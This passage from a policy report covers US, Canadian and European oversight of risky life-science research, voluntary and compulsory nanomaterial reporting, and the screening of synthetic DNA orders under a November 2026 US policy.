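Auditors may also fail to recognise that a statement is false. If they recognised only half of the false statements they examined, the 42% would rise to 67%.

The board could struggle to audit anything close to a quarter of the negative statements agencies send it. If it received 10,000 a year, it would have to audit 2,500, or about ten every working day. The group it replaces handled four projects in seven years.

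Even a modest chance of losing five years' funding should deter most scientists from lying. It will do less to prevent honest mistakes, because a scientist who thinks her experiment is harmless has no reason to fear an audit. Auditing a random sample is still an improvement on the 2017 framework, under which nobody outside the funding agencies routinely looked at the projects those agencies had decided not to refer.

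### The missing guidance

Agencies have not yet explained how they will apply the definitions, and the policy is unclear about when they must. One passage gives a 180-day deadline, which falls in January 2027. Another gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, a deadline that passed on 17 November 2026. The two deadlines may be for separate documents, but the policy does not make that clear. Many summaries, including NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), mention only the 120-day period. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also gave mid-November as the policy's expected start.

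The federal board was due by 18 October. According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a federally funded research centre will run it to keep it independent, and details will follow. By early December there was no public sign of a working board or of the agencies' guidance. Projects that the NIH flagged in 2025 stay suspended until both exist.

### The case for a ban and the case against

Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, welcomed the policy in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit ban on this research. Reason reported that when Trump signed the 2025 order, Bhattacharya argued that such experiments do "not protect us from pandemics" and could start one by accident. A separate U.S. Government summary presents the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

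Supporters have a reasonable argument based on the history of review. The 2017 group let two of the most disputed bird flu projects continue, so anyone who thinks the risk of such work can never be justified would want a ban instead of another committee. The claim about clarity is much weaker, because the policy replaces "reasonably anticipated" with "substantial risk", which is no easier to measure. If experts think an experiment has a 10% chance of making a virus more contagious, it is unclear whether that risk is substantial or the project merely has potential. The policy's definition of potential sets only the lower limit, a "non-trivial likelihood".

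Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter controls, shares this concern. He cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. But he told a reporter, in an article summarised by SEJ, that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". A footnote requires officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, which a generous official could use to approve almost anything. A cautious official could find some risk in most work on infectious disease and restrict it.

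Gronvall expects the restrictive outcome. She told the same reporter that the policy seemed "intended to put a chill" on infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) raised a similar objection, calling the line between the forbidden and reviewable categories ambiguous and pointing out that the definitions are broad while the penalty is high. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should spend money on safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Segal and Gronvall both speak for people whose work the rules restrict, but a university that could lose its life-science funding over one experiment does have good reason to turn down anything doubtful.

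There is little evidence on what benefits a ban would sacrifice. In 2023 GAO said without qualification that this type of research had led to flu vaccines. Three years later, after reviewing the literature, it found no broad agreement on how far the most worrying experiments had directly contributed to vaccines or treatments. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed thought the experiments had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. Seven of the eight knew of no outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research, while the eighth was convinced that COVID-19 had.

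Both sides would benefit if the new board published its decisions. If it explained why it had approved one flu experiment and rejected another, researchers could compare their own plans with real cases. The annual report could include these explanations, but the policy requires it to cover only the board's recommendations and lets the board withhold sensitive details.

### Extending the biosafety committees

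The guidelines that created the biosafety committees cover genetic engineering, so a laboratory growing natural tuberculosis bacteria could fall outside them even though its staff face a serious risk of infection. The NIH's draft replacement of August 2026 would cover natural germs that cause human disease, along with toxins and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease. It would also apply to privately funded research at any institution that takes NIH money. Low-risk genetic engineering would require less paperwork.

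Under the changes set out in NIH (2026), institutions would promise in writing to follow the policy and get the NIH's approval of that promise every four years, instead of sending the NIH a list of committee members every year. They would keep the list on their own websites. They would also have to report any confirmed or suspected infection caught in a laboratory, any release that might endanger the community, and every incident at containment levels 3 and 4. Current rules already require reports of serious accidents, but a standard form would make them easier to count and compare.

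The public could comment until 19 October. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, which it has not yet announced.

### Licensing laboratories in Canada

All these American policies depend on federal money. A private company with no grants can ignore them unless it handles a germ or toxin on a separate list of "select agents", which laboratories must register by law. GAO found that adding a new germ to that list can be awkward in an emergency. Officials did not list the COVID-19 virus because hospitals and testing laboratories would have faced extra reporting and inspections.

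Canada regulates laboratories based on the germs they handle rather than who funds them. Since December 2015, the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act has required most laboratories working with germs that can cause human disease to have a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, whether they belong to a university, a hospital or a company. Inspectors can visit, and the agency can suspend a licence. When applying for a licence, research institutions must explain how they will manage biological risks, including dual-use ones. Laboratories must report accidental exposures, and the agency publishes yearly figures.

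Canadian licensing closes the largest gap in the American system, but it can't directly replace the new federal board. A licence usually covers a laboratory's activities in general, so the institution still makes many of the decisions about particular experiments. Like attestations, licensing also relies on honest staff. In 2021 Canada's top-security laboratory in Winnipeg, which belonged to the same agency that issues the licences, dismissed two scientists. Government records released later showed that investigators had found undisclosed work with Chinese institutions.

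## Did voluntary reporting work for nanotechnology?

In the 2000s, several governments asked companies to report voluntarily if they were making or using nanomaterials. The governments did not know which companies these were, whereas regulators of dangerous biology usually know which laboratories they are dealing with. Few companies responded. Only 31 reported to the US scheme, and its organisers estimated that about 90% of the materials likely to be on sale went unreported. Compulsory rules later produced many more reports, though often of poor quality. All these schemes covered very small particles, whereas the first nanotechnology guidelines had covered machines that copy themselves.

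### Guidelines for machines that did not exist

In February 1999 twelve people, including Drexler and Merkle, met in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute published a version for comment in June 2000. The main rule, which Kurzweil cited in reply to Joy, prohibited machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

Designers could follow this rule by using Merkle's broadcast architecture, or by making machines depend on an ingredient not found in nature. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, thought these methods would almost eliminate the chance of a machine copying itself outside a highly artificial setting. The guidelines also suggested encrypting a machine's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it, which would prevent the machine from evolving a way around its safeguards.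 Bacteria can evolve because they survive some copying errors, and a few errors make them better at reproducing.

In a May 2000 discussion of the guidelines, Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would let insurers charge less for safer designs. Car insurers can set prices this way because they have records of millions of accidents. No such records existed for replicators, and no insurer could pay for the destruction of the living world.

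By 2006 the guidelines included three scorecards, on which professionals, companies and governments rated themselves from 0 to 5. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, admitted that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had made the guidelines harder to accept.

Abbott, Marchant and Corley (2012), in *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, found that the guidelines had little direct effect because the technology did not exist, but credited them with building a strong ethical consensus against self-copying devices. Their example is a 2004 design study for NASA, whose engineers took care to follow the guidelines. One design study is thin evidence of a consensus, and agreeing not to build such devices was easy because nobody knew how to build them.

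### Could anyone build an assembler?

In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* that self-copying assemblers were impossible. Assemblers would have to copy themselves to be useful, because a single one placing a billion atoms a second, the speed Smalley assumed, would need about 19 million years to make 12 grams of carbon. But if each assembler contained a billion atoms and copied itself every second, there would be about a billion billion of them after a minute, and together they could make the 12 grams in less than a thousandth of a second. Drexler's own designs worked a thousand times more slowly, so reaching that number would take about 17 hours.

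Smalley objected that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would have to hold many atoms at once. Its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off in the right place.

Drexler answered that the ribosome, a machine in living cells, already builds proteins piece by piece without these problems. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that biology cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would need neither water nor enzymes, because they would bring reactive molecules together in exact positions. The exchange ended in December 2003 with neither man persuaded.

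The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can build some things, but not that one working without water could build almost anything. Nobody has built an assembler in the 23 years since. That fits Smalley's view, though it is also what one would expect of a very hard problem that attracted little money. In 2004 Drexler, the best-known advocate of assemblers, and his colleague Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology factories would not need self-copying assemblers, the kind that might multiply out of control, because specialised machines fixed in place could do the work.

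### Proposals for a treaty

Some writers wanted governments to ban nanotechnology weapons before anyone had made them, an approach called preventive arms control. In 2002 Sean Howard, a disarmament researcher, proposed an "Inner Space Treaty", a name that recalls the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, argued in a 2006 book for banning most mobile robots smaller than about 20 to 50 centimetres. A size limit is practical because inspectors can measure a robot but cannot easily tell whether its parts came from nanotechnology.

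Others suggested a framework convention, in which countries first agree on general aims and may add binding rules later. No government appears to have opened negotiations on any of these proposals.

The Foresight Institute did not endorse a treaty either. It shared More's worry and warned in its guidelines that even a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Jacobstein added that the scarcity of bomb materials had helped to control nuclear weapons, whereas nanotechnology might need only carbon. He also compared nanotechnology to chemistry rather than chemical weapons, since most of its uses would be peaceful.

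These arguments are stronger against a ban on the whole technology than against bans on particular weapons, which Jacobstein thought might sometimes be appropriate. The 0.01% would also ignore voluntary guidelines, and Jacobstein accepted that a determined adversary could get around most of the safeguards. The larger obstacle to a ban was probably that no such weapons existed, and governments seldom spend years negotiating over a weapon that many chemists think impossible.

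### From replicators to particles

In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that self-copying nanomachines were possible. They were more concerned about loose nanoparticles, which companies were already selling.

A substance can behave differently when its particles are very small. Gold is yellow and hardly reacts with anything, but gold nanoparticles can be red and highly reactive. One reason is that small particles have far more surface for their weight. A one-centimetre cube has a surface of 6 square centimetres. Cutting it into cubes ten nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across increases the total surface to 600 square metres.

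In 2010 GAO reviewed the evidence of harm and reported that some nanoparticles caused more inflammation than larger particles of the same substance, and that some might travel deeper into the lungs. Carbon nanotubes, tiny hollow fibres used to strengthen plastics and sports equipment, can resemble asbestos. In one study, long nanotubes inflamed the abdominal lining of mice. Researchers use that lining as a stand-in for the lining of the human chest, where asbestos causes cancer. But manufacturers make nanotubes in many lengths and by several methods, so a result for one kind may not apply to another.

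Regulators could not judge how many people were at risk without knowing who made nanomaterials and in what amounts, and American law provided little of this information. Companies must notify the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they make a new chemical, but EPA defined a chemical by its molecules, not by the size of its particles. Titanium dioxide was already on the official list of existing chemicals, so a company could start selling a nanoscale version without notifying EPA. Carbon nanotubes did count as new, though some manufacturers were confused about this until EPA clarified it in October 2008.

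### What the voluntary schemes collected

Britain's environment department, Defra, started the first of the two best-known reporting schemes in September 2006. Defra (2006) had explained there was too little evidence to tell whether existing rules covered the risks. Defra asked companies and researchers for information they already had on loose nanomaterials, including their particle size, uses and toxicity.

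By May 2008 Defra had received nine submissions, seven of them from industry, and none in the latest quarter. The government was paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008). Submissions totalled 11 by the end of the year. There seems to be no published estimate of how many there should have been. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the government, suggested making reporting compulsory, according to a news report preserved by News Sniffer.

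EPA launched its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. Companies could join a basic programme and report what they already knew, or join an in-depth one and help pay for new tests. EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the scheme at over 30 meetings. Chemistry World reported that three days after the July deadline only 19 businesses had sent anything, fewer than expected. Late submissions brought the total to 31 companies and 132 materials. Only four companies agreed to take part in testing.

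To see what was missing, EPA compared the submissions with a database of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products. In its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), the agency estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the materials likely to be on the market. The Environmental Defense Fund complained in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* that the submissions contained little safety data, and that companies had claimed much of the rest as confidential. In a later correction, the group put the number of materials at more than 1,800, of which companies had by then reported 123, or less than 7%.

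These percentages are rough. The database mixed commercial products with laboratory samples and included foreign suppliers, which would make the gap look too large. But the inventory covered only products advertised as containing nanomaterials, so it missed others.

The gap looks smaller if different particle sizes of one chemical count only once. On that basis, EPA found 91 existing chemicals in likely commercial use as nanomaterials, and companies had reported 28 of them. But the reports for 13 of the 28 described only research, so companies had reported commercial production of 15 of the 91.

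EPA still called the scheme successful. It had learned how companies used the materials and what precautions they took. It had also discovered several companies that should have filed legal notices for their nanotubes or similar materials but had not. Discoveries like these could discourage other companies from taking part.

Other voluntary efforts gave companies advice without collecting reports. In 2007, the chemical company DuPont and Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund) published a six-step method for assessing a nanomaterial's risks. A company describes the material, follows it from manufacture to disposal, evaluates the risks, chooses precautions, records its decision and later reviews it. By March 2011, people had downloaded the method about 10,000 times, and the International Organization for Standardization had based a standard on it. Abbott and colleagues found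 little public information on whether companies used it. Critics thought it too burdensome for small firms.

The European Commission's 2008 code of conduct had seven principles, such as sustainability and accountability, and asked governments to encourage researchers to follow them. The Commission later found that few people knew of the code and that its principles were too general to apply easily. It had promised to revise the code every two years but had not done so by early 2012.

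The Royal Society, an investment firm and two industry networks launched the Responsible NanoCode in the same year. It also had seven principles, and companies were to follow each one or explain why not. Its founders refused money from nanotechnology companies in order to stay independent, and the project stalled when other funding ran out in the recession.

| Scheme | Known participation | Estimated total |
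|---|---|---|
| British reporting scheme, 2006 | 11 submissions by late 2008 | None found |
| DuPont and Environmental Defense method, 2007 | About 10,000 downloads | No count of companies using it |
| European Commission code, 2008 | No count found | None found |
| Responsible NanoCode, 2008 | No count found | None found |
| EPA basic programme, 2008 | 31 companies, 132 materials | Over 1,800 materials, on one estimate |
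| EPA in-depth programme, 2008 | 4 companies | None found |

### What compulsory reporting added

EPA closed its voluntary scheme in December 2009 and planned to propose a compulsory rule a year later, but did not do so until 2015. The final rule took effect in August 2017 and gave companies a year to report on materials they already made, so the first full set of compulsory reports was due ten years after the voluntary scheme began.

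According to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, companies must report details such as a material's chemical identity and particle size, as far as they know them or can reasonably find out, but they do not have to run new tests. The rule exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million. GAO had warned in 2010 that a small-business exemption could leave out much of the industry, because start-ups were developing many of the materials. EPA does not seem to have published a full count of the reports it received, so it is hard to say how much the rule improved on the voluntary scheme.

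The older legal duty to notify EPA of new chemicals has a clearer record. EPA (2015) counted more than 160 nanoscale materials that companies had reported under it since 2005. In response, EPA required some manufacturers to provide gloves and respirators, limit releases or test for health effects. EPA's figures do not show whether fewer workers fell ill as a result.

Since 2013, France has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year to declare it. The register received about 3,400 declarations in its first year and more than 10,000 in its second. Several companies may declare the same material, so there may be fewer materials than declarations. Much of the tonnage was carbon black and silica, which manufacturers had put into tyres for decades. In 2020 the French health and safety agency, ANSES, found that many declarations lacked the details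 needed to assess risks. Belgium and Denmark also set up registers.

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, originally had no specific requirements for nanomaterials. Since January 2020 companies registering a chemical have had to describe its nanoscale forms and provide safety information on them. Registration starts at one tonne a year, 10,000 times the French threshold, so it can miss materials that companies make in small amounts. Many companies were also slow to update their registrations.

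EU cosmetics law puts more pressure on companies than EPA's voluntary scheme, which had no penalty for incomplete reports. Since 2013, companies have had to notify the European Commission and supply safety data before selling cosmetics that contain certain nanomaterials. In 2024 the Commission banned several of these ingredients, including particles of gold, platinum and copper, after its scientific advisers raised safety concerns. Shops had to stop selling the products by November 2025. A company that left gaps in its data could therefore be barred from selling its product in the EU.

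### Why so few companies took part

Unclear definitions were part of the problem. *Nanotechnology and Voluntary Regulatory Programs* (2011) notes that nanotechnology had no set definition, and some American companies were unsure whether EPA's scheme covered their products. Even a precise definition can give odd results. The EU counts a powder as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, are between 1 and 100 nanometres across. A powder with equal numbers of 50-nanometre and 500-nanometre particles therefore qualifies. The smaller particles make up only 0.1% of its weight, because each larger one is 1,000 times heavier.

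But French companies faced the same confusion about definitions and still sent in thousands of declarations. That confusion better explains why the information was poor than why so few companies reported.

Abbott and colleagues say few companies in the United States took part mainly because they saw little benefit in it and some risk of drawing attention from regulators, campaigners or journalists. They base this explanation on what people from industry and government said at a conference in 2011, not on a survey of companies that stayed away. EPA also did not know which companies to approach, and no single trade association could speak for such a varied industry.

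A hypothetical example shows why companies might not report even if reporting would help them all. Suppose there are 100 companies, and filing a report costs a company $20,000. Each report improves safety and public trust enough to be worth $1,000 to every company, including the one that files it. If all of them report, each spends $20,000 and gains $100,000. But a company's own report returns only $1,000 to it, whatever the others do, so none of them reports unless it has some other reason to.

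A legal duty to report can get regulators more information, but only if they ask specifically about nanomaterials and follow up with companies that don't reply. Pesticide makers, for instance, must register their products with EPA, but the agency's guidelines did not require them to say whether a product contained nanomaterials. GAO found that EPA had unknowingly approved at least one pesticide that did. When California required companies to report on carbon nanotubes, it received 22 responses and published the names of companies that had not replied. That is a high number for one kind of material in one state, given that EPA's voluntary national scheme had attracted only 31 companies.

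Companies will also volunteer if it saves them money. In 2010 twelve American makers of carbon nanomaterials formed the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon, after EPA began to require a 90-day inhalation study for each new nanotube product. The companies offered to test a representative set of materials together, which would cost each of them much less. Two years earlier, when companies could avoid the cost by doing nothing, only four had agreed to similar cooperation under EPA's stewardship programme.

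## Can sellers of DNA and AI chips act as a checkpoint?

EPA struggled to find out who was making nanomaterials. Governments have an easier task with made-to-order DNA and advanced AI chips because only a few companies sell them, and those companies can check each buyer before shipping.

The largest DNA sellers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 or earlier, but only about one seller in ten worldwide makes its screening public. A US policy of 5 November 2026 requires tested screening for DNA bought with federal research money and takes full effect in October 2027. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China by law since 2022. Nvidia, the main maker, has lost much of its Chinese market, but smugglers appear to have moved very large numbers of chips.

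### Why sellers are easier to oversee than buyers

A piece of DNA as long as a gene is hard to make accurately, so few companies do it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts roughly 200 of them, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Including companies that sell only shorter pieces brings the total to more than 700. A government could inspect the sellers in its own country far more easily than every university, drug company and hospital that buys from them.

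Sellers of DNA also know more than most suppliers about what their customers are doing, because each customer has to send the exact sequence, which may be a gene for a glowing protein or part of the smallpox virus. An order for a pipette reveals almost nothing about the experiment. IFP, a Washington think tank, and its partners assessed more than 200 other products and steps that a government might control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as the sale of DNA.

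Screening can work only because knowledge alone is not quite enough in biology, contrary to Joy's fears. Someone who downloads a virus's genome still needs physical DNA, though the price is no longer much of an obstacle. In 2002 American scientists made poliovirus from its published sequence, using pieces of DNA that anyone could buy. The DNA cost them $300,000, and IFP estimates that it would now cost less than $1,000.

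Screening DNA orders does not cover every route to a dangerous germ. According to 王, Gronvall told *Science* that there are many ways to alter DNA without having it made from scratch. IFP acknowledges that nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so there are no known attacks to judge screening against.

### How a seller screens an order

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an association of DNA makers, set out the usual screening procedure in 2009. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how it works.

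The seller's software compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous germs or toxins. It also works out which protein the DNA would produce and compares that with known proteins. A resemblance doesn't prove that an order is dangerous, because harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives. In 2010 the US government therefore advised sellers to use a "best match" test, under which an order needed a closer look only if it resembled a regulated germ or toxin more than it resembled anything else.

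Sellers also check the customer. IGSC members ask for the customer's institution, shipping address and contact details, and compare the customer's name with government lists of people they may not supply. Anyone who orders DNA from a regulated pathogen must explain why they want it, and the seller must independently verify their identity. Later US guidance describes warning signs, such as a project that does not fit the customer's job.

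A human expert then examines each match and accepts the order, asks for more information or rejects it. Suppose a university's vaccine laboratory orders a gene from a regulated virus. The software flags the order, the expert finds the laboratory's published papers and confirms the project with its biosafety office, and the company ships the gene. If a stranger with no laboratory ordered the same gene and could not explain why, the company should refuse. If still worried, it should also call the FBI, whose field offices have staff to take such calls.

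Epstein and colleagues note that companies find reporting difficult because customers trust them with commercial secrets. Encryption can protect those secrets during the earlier steps. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. This keeps the customer's design private and stops anyone from extracting the list.

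### Ten bad orders in a million

Most of the orders that screening software flags will be harmless, even if the software is very accurate. Suppose sellers receive a million orders, of which ten are malicious. The software catches 95% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average it will flag nine or ten malicious orders and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flagged order in 1,050 is malicious.

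| False-alarm rate | Harmless orders flagged | Malicious orders flagged, on average | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 106 |

This is why sellers need human reviewers. If reviewers clear 99% of the honest customers and recognise 90% of the malicious ones, they will refuse about 100 honest customers and stop eight or nine of the ten malicious orders. The FBI could investigate 109 cases much more easily than 10,000. But the reviewers will also approve about one malicious order that the software had caught. In practice they may do worse, because people who see a thousand harmless cases for every real one can easily stop expecting one.

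In a study cited by IFP, help from AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 with a human reviewer to $1.18, with accuracy at least as good. At those prices, checking 10,000 customers would cost about $140,000 with human reviewers or $12,000 with help from AI. Both figures may be too low, because suspicious customers will probably take longer than average to check.

The 1% in the example is only an illustration, because companies seldom publish measured false-alarm rates. A group of German DNA makers complained of frequent false alarms in 2008. The rate depends heavily on which sequences count as dangerous, since even a deadly virus has genes that do no harm by themselves. The first draft of a US framework in 2024 covered every sequence found only in a regulated germ. After objections, the final version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. That should reduce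 false alarms, but sellers could now miss a harmful gene whose function is not yet known.

### From an industry club to a federal condition

In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter invented a company and had a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The reporter found that many sellers did not always screen their orders. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, but it relied on volunteers and became inactive.

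Three years later the industry argued about how careful screening had to be. The German group wanted experts to examine doubtful orders. Two of the largest makers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic comparison with a fixed list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Competition might have pushed the industry towards the cheapest method, but criticism from others in the field soon led the two companies to drop the idea. In November 2009 they joined three others in founding the IGSC, whose procedure included human review.

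In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance asking sellers of double-stranded DNA, the usual form of a finished gene, to detect dangerous sequences as short as 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. By 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, had found that most sellers were following it. The institute also pointed out that federally funded scientists bought so much DNA that the government could influence the market by telling them which sellers to use. The national biosecurity board had recommended in 2006 that the government do this.

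The government did not try this until 2024, when the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the White House science office (OSTP), told federally funded researchers to buy only from sellers that followed its rules. Sellers only had to declare that they complied. The government planned tests to check their compliance, but the agencies responsible had not produced any when President Trump cancelled the underlying order in January 2025. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) included a draft guide to help sellers comply.

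The framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, the order that also suspended dangerous gain-of-function research told officials to replace it within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, researchers disagreed about whether voluntary guidance from 2023 still applied, according to Epstein and colleagues.

| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
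|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Condition of federal research money | Condition of federal research money |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 letters | 200, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 letters |
| Who tests the screening | Nobody | Nobody; sellers vouch for themselves | NIST, the federal standards agency |
| Benchtop machines | Not covered | Makers check the buyer | The machine must also refuse unapproved jobs |

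### What the November 2026 policy requires

Under the new policy, known as NSTM-6, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, including subcontractors, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for such rules, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years to qualify.

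NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. It will also send test orders to see whether suppliers and their software catch them. These tests are the biggest improvement on the 2024 framework, under which a seller with poor software could have declared itself compliant in good faith. The companies that run the software must report flagged orders directly to the federal authorities, so reporting will not depend only on a seller's willingness to upset a customer.

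Benchtop machines need separate rules because their owners can make DNA without placing an order. Under the policy, new machines must reject any job that a verified screener has not authorised. NIST will set the conditions for limited offline use.

The penalties are like those in the July 2026 policy on dangerous research, including up to five years without federal funding and liability under the False Claims Act.

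The government is phasing in these duties over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and a co-founder of SecureDNA, agreed that the policy would make DNA harder to misuse. But he called some of its key wording vague, doubted that the 50-letter threshold was low enough, and expected a lot of extra work for biosafety officers.

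### How many sellers screen, and how well

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers, about 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. The true proportion is probably higher because some companies screen without advertising it. The share of orders screened must be higher still, since the biggest sellers belong to the IGSC. Coverage is especially thin in Africa, where researchers interviewed in 15 countries said the companies they used did little or no screening, mainly because few governments there had any rules.

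Screening does not always work where it exists. In a 2023 test, 36 of 38 providers filled orders that the researchers believed effective screening should have stopped. The IGSC called the study mislading because the sellers knew the orders were connected with well-known laboratories at MIT, and it said its members had followed their procedures correctly. IFP accepts that the method was controversial but says several other studies, done with industry and government, reached the same general conclusion. Those studies are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check them.

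In October 2025, a group that included Microsoft and two large DNA makers reported that some screening tools could miss harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The group then helped write a software update, after which the tools missed only about 3% of the test sequences. That figure applies to one set of designs, and newer AI models may produce different ones, so NIST will have to keep repeating its tests.

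Sentinel Bio's target of 80% of sellers comes from the plan it wrote with IFP. They modelled a malicious buyer who might give up before ordering, order from a company that screens, find one that does not, or try again after a refusal. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, but the benefit grew quickly after about 50 to 60%. The figure comes from advocates, since Sentinel Bio funds screening projects, and it depends on guesses about how a rare kind of criminal behaves.

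The chance of catching a dangerous order depends on whether the buyer knows which sellers screen. If 80% of sellers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders, there is a 72% chance that a seller picked at random will flag the buyer's first order. If only 10% screen, the chance is 9%. In both cases, the chance falls to zero if the buyer knows which sellers don't screen and orders from one of them.

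This seems to support the worry that one careless seller can undo the work of all the others. IFP replies that a malicious buyer takes a risk by looking for a careless seller if the careful ones keep records and report suspicious customers. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars those were.

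The comparison is helpful but too optimistic. A professional thief steals many cars, so even a 2% risk per theft adds up, whereas a terrorist might need only a few orders. The police also learn that a car is stolen when its owner calls them, but the FBI would have to pick out the terrorist from many harmless customers whose orders had raised false alarms.

IFP's argument is also a reason not to publish lists of companies that screen, since these help a malicious buyer work out which companies to try. Johns Hopkins University kept a public list of sellers that had signed up to the 2024 framework, so that funded researchers knew where to buy. Researchers will need similar information about Adherent Suppliers. Requiring every seller to screen would largely solve this problem.

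### Private buyers, foreign sellers and an unfunded agency

The November policy does not stop a private company or an individual from buying from a seller that does no screening. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Sellers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy does not require it. A seller with only private customers would pay for screening and gain little, much like the nanomaterial companies that had no reason of their own to report.

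Foreign sellers must meet the American standard only if they want customers with American grants, but that can be a strong incentive. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that buyers in the United States make 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. China has no national screening rules, yet BGI and other large Chinese sellers belong to the IGSC.

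NIST may not be able to do everything the policy requires. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and the White House announced no new money for them. Endy warned that the agency had a lot to do in a short time. If NIST verifies software late, few suppliers will be certified by October 2027, and the government will have to choose between delaying the rules and making it harder for researchers to buy DNA.

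Older benchtop machines are another gap. The policy covers new ones, but Gronvall pointed out that many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but does not require them to. A future president could also change or cancel the policy, as Trump did with the 2024 framework.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), in January 2026. It would make every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States screen orders and verify customers, and the Commerce Department would draw up the list of sequences to screen for. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*,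 the bill also provides for audits and adversarial tests. The other bill, H.R. 10197, is in the House.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in 2027. A new Congress begins that January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then. Legislators in New York and California have proposed state laws. When Maryland considered one in 2021, a technology trade group objected that sellers would face different rules in different states, and the sponsors withdrew it.

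Unusually, many of these companies want a federal law, because those that already screen compete with others that avoid the cost. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, called for compulsory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included the Nobel Prize-winning chemist David Baker and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Mehta and Hopkins warn that compulsory rules may favour large sellers, which can afford compliance staff, over small ones. Free screening software reduces this problem, but someone still has to review the orders it flags.

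Some researchers think compulsory screening would be mostly for show because, as Epstein and colleagues summarise their view, most buyers work at institutions that already have safety rules and committees. This is a reasonable description of typical customers, but a screening law is aimed at the few who work elsewhere or evade their committees.

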